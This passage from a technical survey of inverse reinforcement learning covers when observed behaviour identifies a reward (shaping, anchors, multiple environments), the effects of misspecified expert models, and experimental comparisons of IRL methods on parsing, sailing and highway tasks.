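Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this ambiguity for any finite MDP with $\gamma<1$ and a softmax expert with soft Q-values. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

For any function $v$, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its soft value function. When $\alpha=1$, setting $v=0$ gives the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$, which GenPQR uses as its starting point. With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains free.

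An optimal expert's behavior determines even less of the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that one can again choose any value for each state and then make each inferior action worse than the best by any positive amount. If each of the 100 states has a single best action, the gaps between it and the other three actions add 300 free numbers to the 100 free values. The theorem assumes that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time, because otherwise the learner could not distinguish a tie from a strict preference.

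### Potential shaping

Any two rewards from Cao and colleagues' formula differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It uses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. If the middle state has a potential of 5 and all others zero, the agent's reward on the safe road is 5 higher on the first stretch and 5 lower on the second. The potential must be zero once the trip has ended, because the agent would otherwise keep the bonus.

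To see why the policy stays the same, suppose that shaping changes the value of each state from $V(s)$ to $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. The new Q-value is then

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[V(s')-\Phi(s')\big]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the maximum and the log-sum-exp over actions also fall by $\Phi(s)$, as assumed. The differences between action values do not change, so optimal and softmax policies stay the same.

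Skalse and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the next state, which adds another kind of ambiguity. For example, an extra 10 for a successful shortcut and a loss of 10 for a failed one cancel out on average, so the driver's choices cannot reveal them.

### When the roads change

All three rewards in this table explain the driver's choices perfectly, and potential shaping turns each into the others. Once a road crew has made the shortcut 90% reliable, the safe road's advantage becomes $0.1(g-b)+c$, and the three rewards lead to different predictions of what the driver will do.

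| Goal $g$ | Ditch $b$ | Cost of the shortcut $c$ | Safe road before repair | Safe road after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 80% | 57% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| −1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 80% | 92% |

A driver who fears the ditch returns to the shortcut, while one who only dislikes the bumps does not. A driver who wants to end up in the ditch has less reason than before to put up with the bumps. $g-b$ can take any value, so for any share strictly between 0% and 100%, some reward that fits the original choices predicts that share.

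The shaping terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to compute them. All three rewards predict the same response to a change that doesn't affect those probabilities, such as a toll.

Rewards that depend on the next state transfer even less reliably. After the repair, the extra 10 for success and the loss of 10 for failure no longer cancel, so they raise the shortcut's expected reward by 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities have changed, such changes to the reward can give that action any expected reward in the new environment.

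### Anchor actions

Economists often remove the ambiguity with anchor actions, whose rewards they treat as known, as GLADIUS does. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, Cao and colleagues' formula becomes an equation for the unknown values:

$$v(s)=r(s,a_s)-\frac1\alpha\log\pi(a_s|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a_s)\,v(s').$$

There is one linear equation per state, and when $\gamma<1$ they have exactly one solution. The values then determine all the other rewards.

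Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". A false anchor still gives a perfect fit, so the researcher cannot detect the error from the data. In the shortcut example, the anchors are $g$ and $b$. Suppose their true values are 1.39 and −1.39, but the researcher assumes 1 and 0. The method then attributes part of the driver's caution to a shortcut penalty of 0.89, and predicts 73% safe trips after the repair instead of 57%.

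If $g$ and $b$ are wrong by the same amount, the prediction is still correct. Likewise, in an endless task, an equal error in every anchor only adds a constant to the whole reward. Errors that differ between states generally have the same effect as potential shaping, so they can't be detected until the transitions change.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers can stop at any episode, and the researchers set the reward for leaving to zero. This seems reasonable if readers who leave stop paying and reading, but less so if they switch to a rival series whose appeal varies over time.

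### Watching the expert in two environments

A learner who watches the driver both before and after the repair does not need an anchor. If the share of safe trips falls from 80% to 57%, the two equations are

$$0.5(g-b)+c=1.39\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.1(g-b)+c=0.28.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $g-b\approx2.77$, and hence $c\approx0$.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two softmax experts with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors determine that reward up to a constant, provided that the environments are "value-distinguishing". This condition concerns functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ that satisfy

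$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. The environments are value-distinguishing if this is possible only when at least one of the two functions is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of shaping: identification fails if non-trivial potentials, one for each environment, can turn the true reward into the same new reward.

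Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. Let $P_a$ and $\tilde P_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma P_{a_1}&I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma P_{a_{|A|}}&I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

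The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for the value of each state in each environment. Its rank is at most $2|S|-1$, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a 100-square grid, where random movement replaced the chosen move 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. Two experts with different discount factors on the same grid were also enough to recover it.

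Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If the road crew had raised the shortcut's reliability only from 50% to 51%, the subtraction would give $0.01(g-b)$. Dividing by 0.01 to recover $g-b$ would multiply any error in the measured difference by 100. With a repair to 90%, the error is multiplied by 2.5.

A learner who can design the environments needs few of them, even with an optimal expert. Suppose the safe road leads to a village, which the driver likes less than the goal but more than the ditch, and the learner can set the shortcut's chance of success. The driver switches roads when the shortcut becomes as good as the village. Each new setting can halve the range of possible switching points, so ten settings determine the village's value to within a thousandth of the difference between the ditch and the goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement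 Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that identifies a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$, except for its scale and level, from $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ environments if the learner can choose them freely.

### Predicting behaviour without the full reward

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified from behavior in any environment. A driver may enjoy sunny days, but the weather does not depend on the route, so this preference never affects the driver's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the full reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

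A taste for sunshine also doesn't matter for predicting which road the driver will take. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for predicting correctly in a new environment. If observing an expert there would reveal nothing further about the reward, then every reward that fits the existing experts gives the right policy. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards gives a worse policy. The learner can check the condition by comparing matrix ranks, without observing the new expert.

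They tested the condition on a grid with 400 states and a wind that blew the agent off course. Experts under four different wind patterns did not determine the reward, but were enough to find the optimal policy under a new pattern. In a model of company investment with random changes in productivity, two experts gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 required, but the learner could still predict investment at a different level of volatility. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, two experts determined it exactly, with no free constant.

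### When one environment is enough

A time limit can make a single environment enough to identify the reward, because an expert with the same reward function at every step acts differently as the deadline approaches. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies experts that choose actions by a softmax over soft Q-values, in deterministic environments with one starting state. In this setting, the probabilities of complete paths determine their total rewards up to a constant, so the remaining question is whether these totals determine the reward of each step.

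Suppose a commuter can only alternate between home and work. Without discounting, adding 1 to every reward at home and subtracting 1 from every reward at work changes all paths of the same length equally, so the commuter behaves the same under both rewards. Letting the commuter stay at home for a step removes this ambiguity, because paths of the same length can then contain different numbers of steps in each place.

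Kim and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when every state and action can eventually lead to every other. The reward of each step is then determined up to a constant, given a long enough time limit, if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. They suggest that researchers studying a mouse's preferences in a maze should give the mouse somewhere to stay still.

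Random transitions can prevent identification. If every action is equally likely to lead to any state, an extra reward in one state never affects the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments in which the actions differ enough, meaning that there are at least as many actions with independent outcome probabilities as possible next states. The start state in the shortcut example fails this condition because it has only two actions, the two roads, but three possible next states, the middle state, the goal and the ditch.

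If only states have rewards, and the middle state is worth $m$, the driver's choices determine only the sum $m+(g-b)/2=1.39$. If there were also a third road that always led to the ditch, we could work out $g-b$ from how often the driver chose the shortcut over that road, and then solve for $m$.

### What comparisons add

A learner can ask somebody which of two trajectories is better instead of watching an expert. Skalse and colleagues compare what different data sources leave undetermined about the reward in a single environment. They model the noisy sources with a softmax whose confidence parameter the learner knows.

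| Source | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | The value of every state and the size of every mistake |
| Softmax policy | Potential shaping, and changes that cancel across an action's outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
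| Exact rankings of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes much more |

Comparing fragments is so informative because a fragment can be a single step, and comparing that step with doing nothing directly reveals its reward.

Noisy comparisons are more useful than exact ones because the error rate shows how far apart two options are. An exact ranking might place the goal above the village and the village above the ditch, but would not show whether the village is better than an even chance of the goal or the ditch. These results require unlimited data and the right model of the noise. Gleave and Toyer add that comparisons take more mental effort to make.

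### The whole set or a single reward

Most classical methods return one reward from the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the data, and their predictions can depend on how they choose it. Among the rewards that fit the driver with a possible shortcut cost, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values has $g=b=0$ and $c=1.39$, which predicts that the driver will not respond to the repair. The one with the smallest sum of squares has $g=0.46$, $b=-0.46$ and $c=0.92$, which predicts 73% safe trips. Rolland and colleagues note that none of the usual selection rules is guaranteed to find the true reward.

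A learner that keeps the whole feasible set can report a range instead. If the researcher knows only that $g-b$ lies between 0 and 4, the predicted share of safe trips after the repair is between 45% and 80%. Knowing more about the driver would narrow this range, but watching more trips on the unrepaired road would not.

With limited data, the learner must also estimate the feasible set. In Cao and colleagues' formula for a softmax expert, with $v$ fixed, errors can come from the estimates of $\log\pi$ and of the transition probabilities. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations, so halving them takes four times as much data. Rare actions need the most data. To estimate $\log\pi(a|s)$ with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 400 visits to the state if the expert takes the action 20% of the time, and about 9,900 if it's 1% of the time.

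Rolland and colleagues prove that estimating the transition matrices to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. They also show how to account for these errors in their rank test, which matters because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank.

An optimal expert's choices are easier to learn but give less information about the transitions. Suppose that the middle state has a reward $m$, the shortcut succeeds with probability $q$, and the driver always takes the safe road. The feasible set is then

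$$m+(1-q)(g-b)\ge0.$$

If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, an error of 0.05 in $q$ moves the boundary for $m$ by up to 0.1. This driver never takes the shortcut, and estimating $q$ with a standard error of 0.05 would require 100 trips on it. A standard error of 0.005 would require 10,000.

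## What happens when the expert model is wrong?

The feasible set is sure to contain the true reward only if the expert chooses the way the learner assumes. Suppose an absent-minded driver passes two junctions and, at each one, takes the wrong exit on one trip in five, regardless of how much reward the mistake loses. The mistake loses 0.1 at one junction and 100 at the other. A learner who assumes a softmax driver with $\alpha=1$ infers that both mistakes lose $\ln4\approx1.39$. The learner correctly identifies the better exit at each junction, but assigns the same loss to two mistakes whose true losses differ by a factor of 1,000.

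This mismatch between the expert model and the expert's actual behavior is called misspecification. Some misspecification is unavoidable when the expert is a person, because no simple formula fully describes human choices.

### Which mismatches are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes the function $f$, but the expert follows $g$. With unlimited data and a true reward $R^*$, the learner finds a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

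$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

An assumed expert model $f$ is called robust to the true model $g$ if every reward $R_h$ that the learner could infer from the expert's behaviour is equivalent to the true reward $R^*$. The definition also requires that the learner would succeed if $f$ were correct, and that $g$ never produces behaviour that is impossible under $f$.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The reward learned from the absent-minded driver meets only the weaker standard, because it gives the same value to a policy that errs only at the minor junction and one that errs only at the serious junction.

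| Assumed expert | Learner finds the right optimal policies if | Learner ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | The model is exactly right | Almost never, even if the model is right |
| Softmax with hard Q-values | The expert sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The expert fits the model, with any confidence $\alpha$ |
| Softmax with soft Q-values | No simple condition is known | The expert fits the model, with any weight on entropy |

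A wrong $\alpha$ is harmless by these standards because it only rescales the reward. Confusing the two softmax models is more serious. Suppose the middle state in the shortcut example has two equally good roads to the goal, and a driver with soft values slightly prefers the ditch to the goal, with $g-b=-1$. The extra road adds $\ln2$ to the soft value of the safe route, so the driver takes that route on 55% of trips. A learner that assumes hard values wrongly infers that the driver prefers the goal, with $g-b\approx0.39$.

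### Why almost the right discount factor may not be enough

None of the three expert models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a nearly correct value does not guarantee similar policies. In 2022 they had presumed that it would still lead to similar policies.

The reason is potential shaping. We can take a reward that fits the driver, add 900 for entering the middle state and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. With $\gamma=0.9$ the changes cancel, because the later loss is worth 900 at the start. With $\gamma=0.91$ it is worth 910, so the safe road becomes worse by 10. Increasing the bonus and penalty in proportion can make this difference as large as we like, however close the two discount factors are.

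Wrong transitions have a similar effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each outcome, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so the expert behaves identically under them. If the floor is not slippery, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

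Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance called STARC. They replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by changes that cancel across an action's outcomes. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and halve the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in reverse. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The distance also bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

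If the discount factor or even one transition probability is wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Small errors in the observed policy can be worse. With $\alpha=1$, a driver with $g=10$ and $b=9.98$ takes the safe road on 50.25% of trips, and a driver with the two rewards swapped takes it on 49.75%, so the two behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this problem.

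These are worst-case results. Restricting the reward can rule out the worst cases, but this helps only if the restriction is true. Suppose only the goal and the ditch have rewards, with $b=-g$, and this restriction is built into the learner. If the learner assumes no discounting, it infers $g\approx1.39$ from the driver's 80/20 split. If the driver in fact discounts the safe road's later arrival by $\gamma=0.9$, the correct value of $g$ is 1.54, so the estimate is only 10% too low.

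### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) presents a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that, in any problem with continuous actions, it is possible to construct an expert who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but leads it to infer a very wrong reward. This expert strongly favours tiny intervals around the actions in the data, but only under certain rewards. Hong and colleagues consider such an expert unlikely in practice.

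Their optimistic result concerns a learner that fits reward parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. If $\theta^*$ is the true value and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's actual policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the expert visits. A better expert model therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the reward error.

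The constant $c$ is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood. For a softmax driver with $\alpha=1$, the curvature with respect to $g-b$ is 0.04 at an 80/20 split, so $2/c$ is 50. At 99/1 the curvature is about 0.0025, so $2/c$ is about 800. The bound is therefore weak if the driver may have strong preferences. The bound also assumes that the data determine a unique reward, which Skalse and Abate point out is often false.

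Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed expert policy affect the inferred reward. They used three grids with lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point with a reward of 1. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the simulated experts either underestimated this risk or gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner assumed neither bias. In every grid, small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

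The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The pad's position was the unknown reward parameter. Ten people played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this human policy into the learner's near-optimal model, the inferred position gradually became more accurate.

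These tests are encouraging, but each had only one unknown reward parameter, which leaves little room for the shaping and cancelling changes that Skalse and Abate's examples rely on. The human experiment also moved the model directly towards the policy that generated the data, but a researcher revising a theory of human behaviour may move it in another direction.

### When biased choices reveal more

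A biased expert is not necessarily harder to learn from. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of departure from optimal choice by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead.

The experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A Bayesian learner knew the expert's exact bias and observed up to 30 steps at a time. It was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignores the data and gives all 64 rewards equal probability has a loss of $\ln64\approx4.16$.

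Seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that led to better inference than optimal behaviour. The exception was a form of loss aversion. With 30 steps, optimism helped most, then a tendency to treat outcomes as more random than they are, and then softmax noise. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias for this comparison, and many other settings made inference worse.

Biased choices reveal more about the reward than optimal choices when they vary more with it. In a driving example, an optimal driver behaves the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who cares less about it merges and stays in lane. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore infer how much the driver cares about speed.

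An observer with the wrong model of the expert may become confident in the wrong reward. If it gives the true reward a probability of one in 1,000, its log loss is 6.9, so it would have done better to ignore the data. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased expert as only noisy could be worse than relying on the prior. They also found evidence that modeling the right type of bias, even with imprecise parameters, was better than assuming only noise.

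### Can behaviour separate reward from rationality?

These results make it tempting to infer the bias and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate them, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. They represent a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. Their argument has five steps:

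1. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Observation therefore does not rule out any reward.
2. A learner might choose the simplest pair of planner and reward, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both.
3. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Some absurd pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest.
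4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

For a driver who always takes the safe road, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the safe road whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for choosing the safe road, 0 for the shortcut |
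| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for choosing the safe road, 0 for the shortcut |
| Plans ahead to get the best result | The goal is better than the ditch |
| Plans ahead to get the worst result | The ditch is better than the goal |

Watching the driver on more roads would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the driver would do in every situation, including after a repair or a toll.

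The fifth step is a conjecture, based on how much detail a realistic account of human bias needs. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when the question is rephrased.

Even if a critic rejects this step, the fourth is enough to stop a simplicity prior from distinguishing a reward from its opposite. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the right answer the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem either.

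### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann's own remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share many such assumptions. The softmax model also includes one, that better actions are more likely.

Evidence about how someone makes a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them. With a real brain, a researcher would first have to work out what each part of the process represents.

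Asking people what they prefer adds information, but interpreting their answers also requires a model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' responses. Some earlier methods used a single confidence parameter for all feedback, or varied it with the annotator's expertise. The paper instead varies it with the responses being judged, because some responses may trigger a bias more than others.

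A third option is to learn the bias from tasks where the reward is known. Suppose a researcher pays drivers to take a particular exit. If the drivers take it on 73% of trips for a payment worth 1 and on 99% for a payment worth 5, they fit a softmax model with $\alpha=1$. If they take it on 80% of trips for either payment, they resemble the absent-minded driver. The researcher can then use whichever model fits better to infer preferences on other roads. This assumes that the drivers value the payments at the stated amounts and make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody is paying them.

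In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues studied how to learn biases from demonstrations and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the bias. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also describe significant practical challenges when a learner infers the expert model and the reward in separate steps.

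### Fitting the expert model along with the reward

IRL methods still usually assume that the expert is close to rational. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe both economics and IRL as inferring people's preferences on the assumption that they maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Recent alternatives usually add a specific departure from this model rather than try to learn an arbitrary planner.

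An expert may also depart from the model because their attention is limited. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on research into how attention and learned habits affect the simplified picture of a task that people use to plan. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets the confidence parameter differ between features of the reward. A person might neglect some features while demonstrating a task, so the robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on them. It then fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations, with higher confidence for the requested features in the second set. The researchers tune the high and low confidence values on simulated feedback, so the results depend on how well the simulation resembles real people.

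*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the expert's policy stays the same. This could matter even in the ten-trip shortcut example. If the driver took the shortcut on the first two trips, ended up in the ditch on the second and then always took the safe road, the split would still be 80/20. A softmax model with a fixed policy would infer $g-b\approx2.77$. But the driver may just have been learning how risky the shortcut was, in which case the two early trips are weak evidence that the driver doesn't mind the ditch.

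## How do the methods compare in direct experiments?

With a simulated expert, researchers choose the true reward and the rule that the expert follows, so they can check an inferred reward directly. They often measure how close the inferred reward is to the true one, using cosine similarity or STARC, for example. Another common score is the value lost under the true reward when an agent follows the best policy for the inferred reward, which many papers call the expected value difference. Researchers also count how often the learned policy chooses the expert's action, repeat these tests in a new environment, and record running times.

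### Why the measures disagree

A method can come first on one measure and last on another. The table returns to two pairs of rewards from earlier examples. In each pair, one is an optimal driver's true reward and the other is the learner's answer:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward $(g,b)$ | (1, −100) | (10, 9.98) |
| Inferred reward $(g,b)$ | (1, 0) | (9.98, 10) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.01 | 1.00 |
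| Same road as the driver? | Yes | No |
| Value lost | 0 | 0.01 |
| Value lost after a toll of 0.6 on the safe road | 49.9 | 0 |

In the first case, the inferred reward is far from the true one but leads to perfect choices until the toll is introduced. In the second, the inferred reward is almost exactly right, yet the learner takes the wrong road. It loses very little reward by doing so because the two roads are almost equally good.

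The measured loss also depends on which policy is scored. Suppose the true reward has $g-b=2.77$ and a margin method infers $g=1$ and $b=-1$. The best policy for the inferred reward always takes the safe road and loses nothing, but a softmax policy for the same reward, with $\alpha=1$, takes the shortcut on 27% of trips and loses 0.37. If the margin method's bound on rewards were 10 instead of 1, the softmax policy would lose almost nothing, even though the method would have no more information about the driver. Rusu and colleagues score both kinds of policy in their simulated tests.

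Potential shaping changes the cosine similarity between rewards but not the behaviour they produce, so STARC removes shaping before measuring distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) includes rewards from maximum entropy IRL and adversarial IRL in its tests of reward distances.

Researchers can also score Bayesian methods by the entropy of the posterior over rewards, which is lower when the posterior is more concentrated. The posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward, so Bajgar and colleagues also track the value lost.

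Without an agreed true reward, researchers can still check whether behaviour in a new environment resembles the expert's. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* computes the policy whose occupancy measure in the new environment is closest to the expert's in the old one. In a small example, planning with an inferred reward produced quite similar behaviour.

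### Training parsers

The broadest comparison of classical methods is *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008), which tested them on parsing, the task of splitting a sentence into nested phrases. The paper treats parsing as a decision problem in which a state is a partly built tree, an action applies a grammar rule to the leftmost unfinished phrase, and each rule has a reward. The demonstrations were trees that people had drawn for *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to 15 words. The learner had to find 3,392 weights, one for each rule.

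Neu and Szepesvári implemented all the methods in one program, which raises the weights of rules that the expert uses more often than the learner. Removing the loss and the penalty on large weights from maximum margin planning gives the perceptron, a simple classical learning rule. Multiplying the weights instead of adding to them gives MWAL, and a particular choice of step sizes and penalty gives Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The maximum entropy version averaged over the 50 best parse trees for each sentence because the full set of states was infinite.

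The score, F1, combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The baseline simply sets each rule's weight from its frequency in the training trees. These results are for training without a penalty on large weights:

| Method | F1, 1 section of training text | F1, 20 sections | F1, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.2 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
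| Projection | 65.8 | 76.8 | – |
| Perceptron | 69.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MWAL | 69.8 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 70.2 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Maximum margin | 70.9 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Policy matching | 70.7 | 88.0 | 88.3 |

The first two columns use the same test sentences, while cross-validation averages over ten splits of the data. On the usual test sentences, policy matching with a penalty on large weights reduced the baseline's error by 26%, and maximum entropy reduced it by 21%. But in cross-validation, neither differed significantly from the other or from maximum margin. All three were significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL.

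The solver's settings could also change how the methods ranked. When the step size shrank in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of passes through the data, maximum entropy scored 87.2, policy matching 86.8 and maximum margin 86.3. With $1/\sqrt k$, maximum entropy came last of the three, but its score hardly changed, which is useful when there is no time to tune the step size. With $1/k$, policy matching beat the baseline by more than two points on F1, but both got 47.6% of whole sentences right.

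The projection algorithm did worse than the baseline for every amount of training data. One likely reason is that a parser needs a single set of weights, whereas Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers a mixture of policies. The amount of data mattered far more than the choice among the other IRL methods. Training on 20 sections instead of one added about 17 points, while those methods never differed by more than 2.4 points.

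This test used real human decisions, but every action had a deterministic outcome. Nobody knows the true reward for grammar rules, so the scores measure imitation rather than how well each method recovered a reward.

### A few wrong turns at sea

Ratia and colleagues compared maximum likelihood, policy matching and MWAL on two gridworlds and a sailing problem. In early trials, they found that randomly placed rewards made poor tests, because a learner could do well just by finding the goal. So they designed one grid with a narrow passage beside a pit, and another with paths the agent had to follow.

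With the full derivative of the Q-values, maximum likelihood, policy matching and MWAL all did well on the grids. In the narrow passage, the expert's return was 0.996, maximum likelihood reached 0.987 and the other two exceeded 0.95. Policy matching and MWAL were less consistent because some of their runs stopped at poor solutions.

The sailing problem separated the methods much more clearly. The sailor had to reach a goal as quickly as possible while the wind changed at random. The reward had six features, including a penalty of 100,000 for sailing into the wind. Each method received 5,120 expert trajectories and ran for 100 rounds. The table gives each method's average return and, in brackets, the share of states in which its learned policy matched the expert's. The expert's return was −11.76.

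| How the learner computes the derivative | Maximum likelihood | Policy matching | MWAL | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion | −11.76 (93.9%) | −1,630 (90.9%) | −15,440 (83.9%) | 332–523 s |
| Optimal policy held fixed | −11.76 (93.9%) | −2,035 (91.1%) | −395 (85.4%) | 48–53 s |
| One step of the recursion | −11.76 (94.5%) | −416 (93.9%) | −16,814 (86.3%) | 35–37 s |

Policy matching and maximum likelihood could both agree with the expert in 93.9% of states and still have returns of −416 and −11.76. Ratia and colleagues traced most of the lost reward to a few moves into the wind. Ignoring discounting, one such move in about 250 trips would explain the whole gap. MWAL's best run agreed with the expert less often than any policy matching run but had a higher return than all of them. These results support Arora and Doshi's warning against counting matching actions.

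The choice of derivative affected running time more than the choice of method. Maximum likelihood did equally well with all three versions of the derivative, and the fastest was almost ten times faster than the full recursion. But the one-step version also made MWAL fail on both grids. The sailing test used over 5,000 trajectories, so it also doesn't show which method needs the least data.

### Highways and coloured objects

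Tests with many irrelevant features are harder for linear methods. In the highway experiment for FIRL, the method that builds features with regression trees, Levine and colleagues simulated an expert who drives fast except in the right lane. They tested each learned policy on a new stretch of road:

| Policy | Wrong actions | Distance from the expert's features | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
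| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

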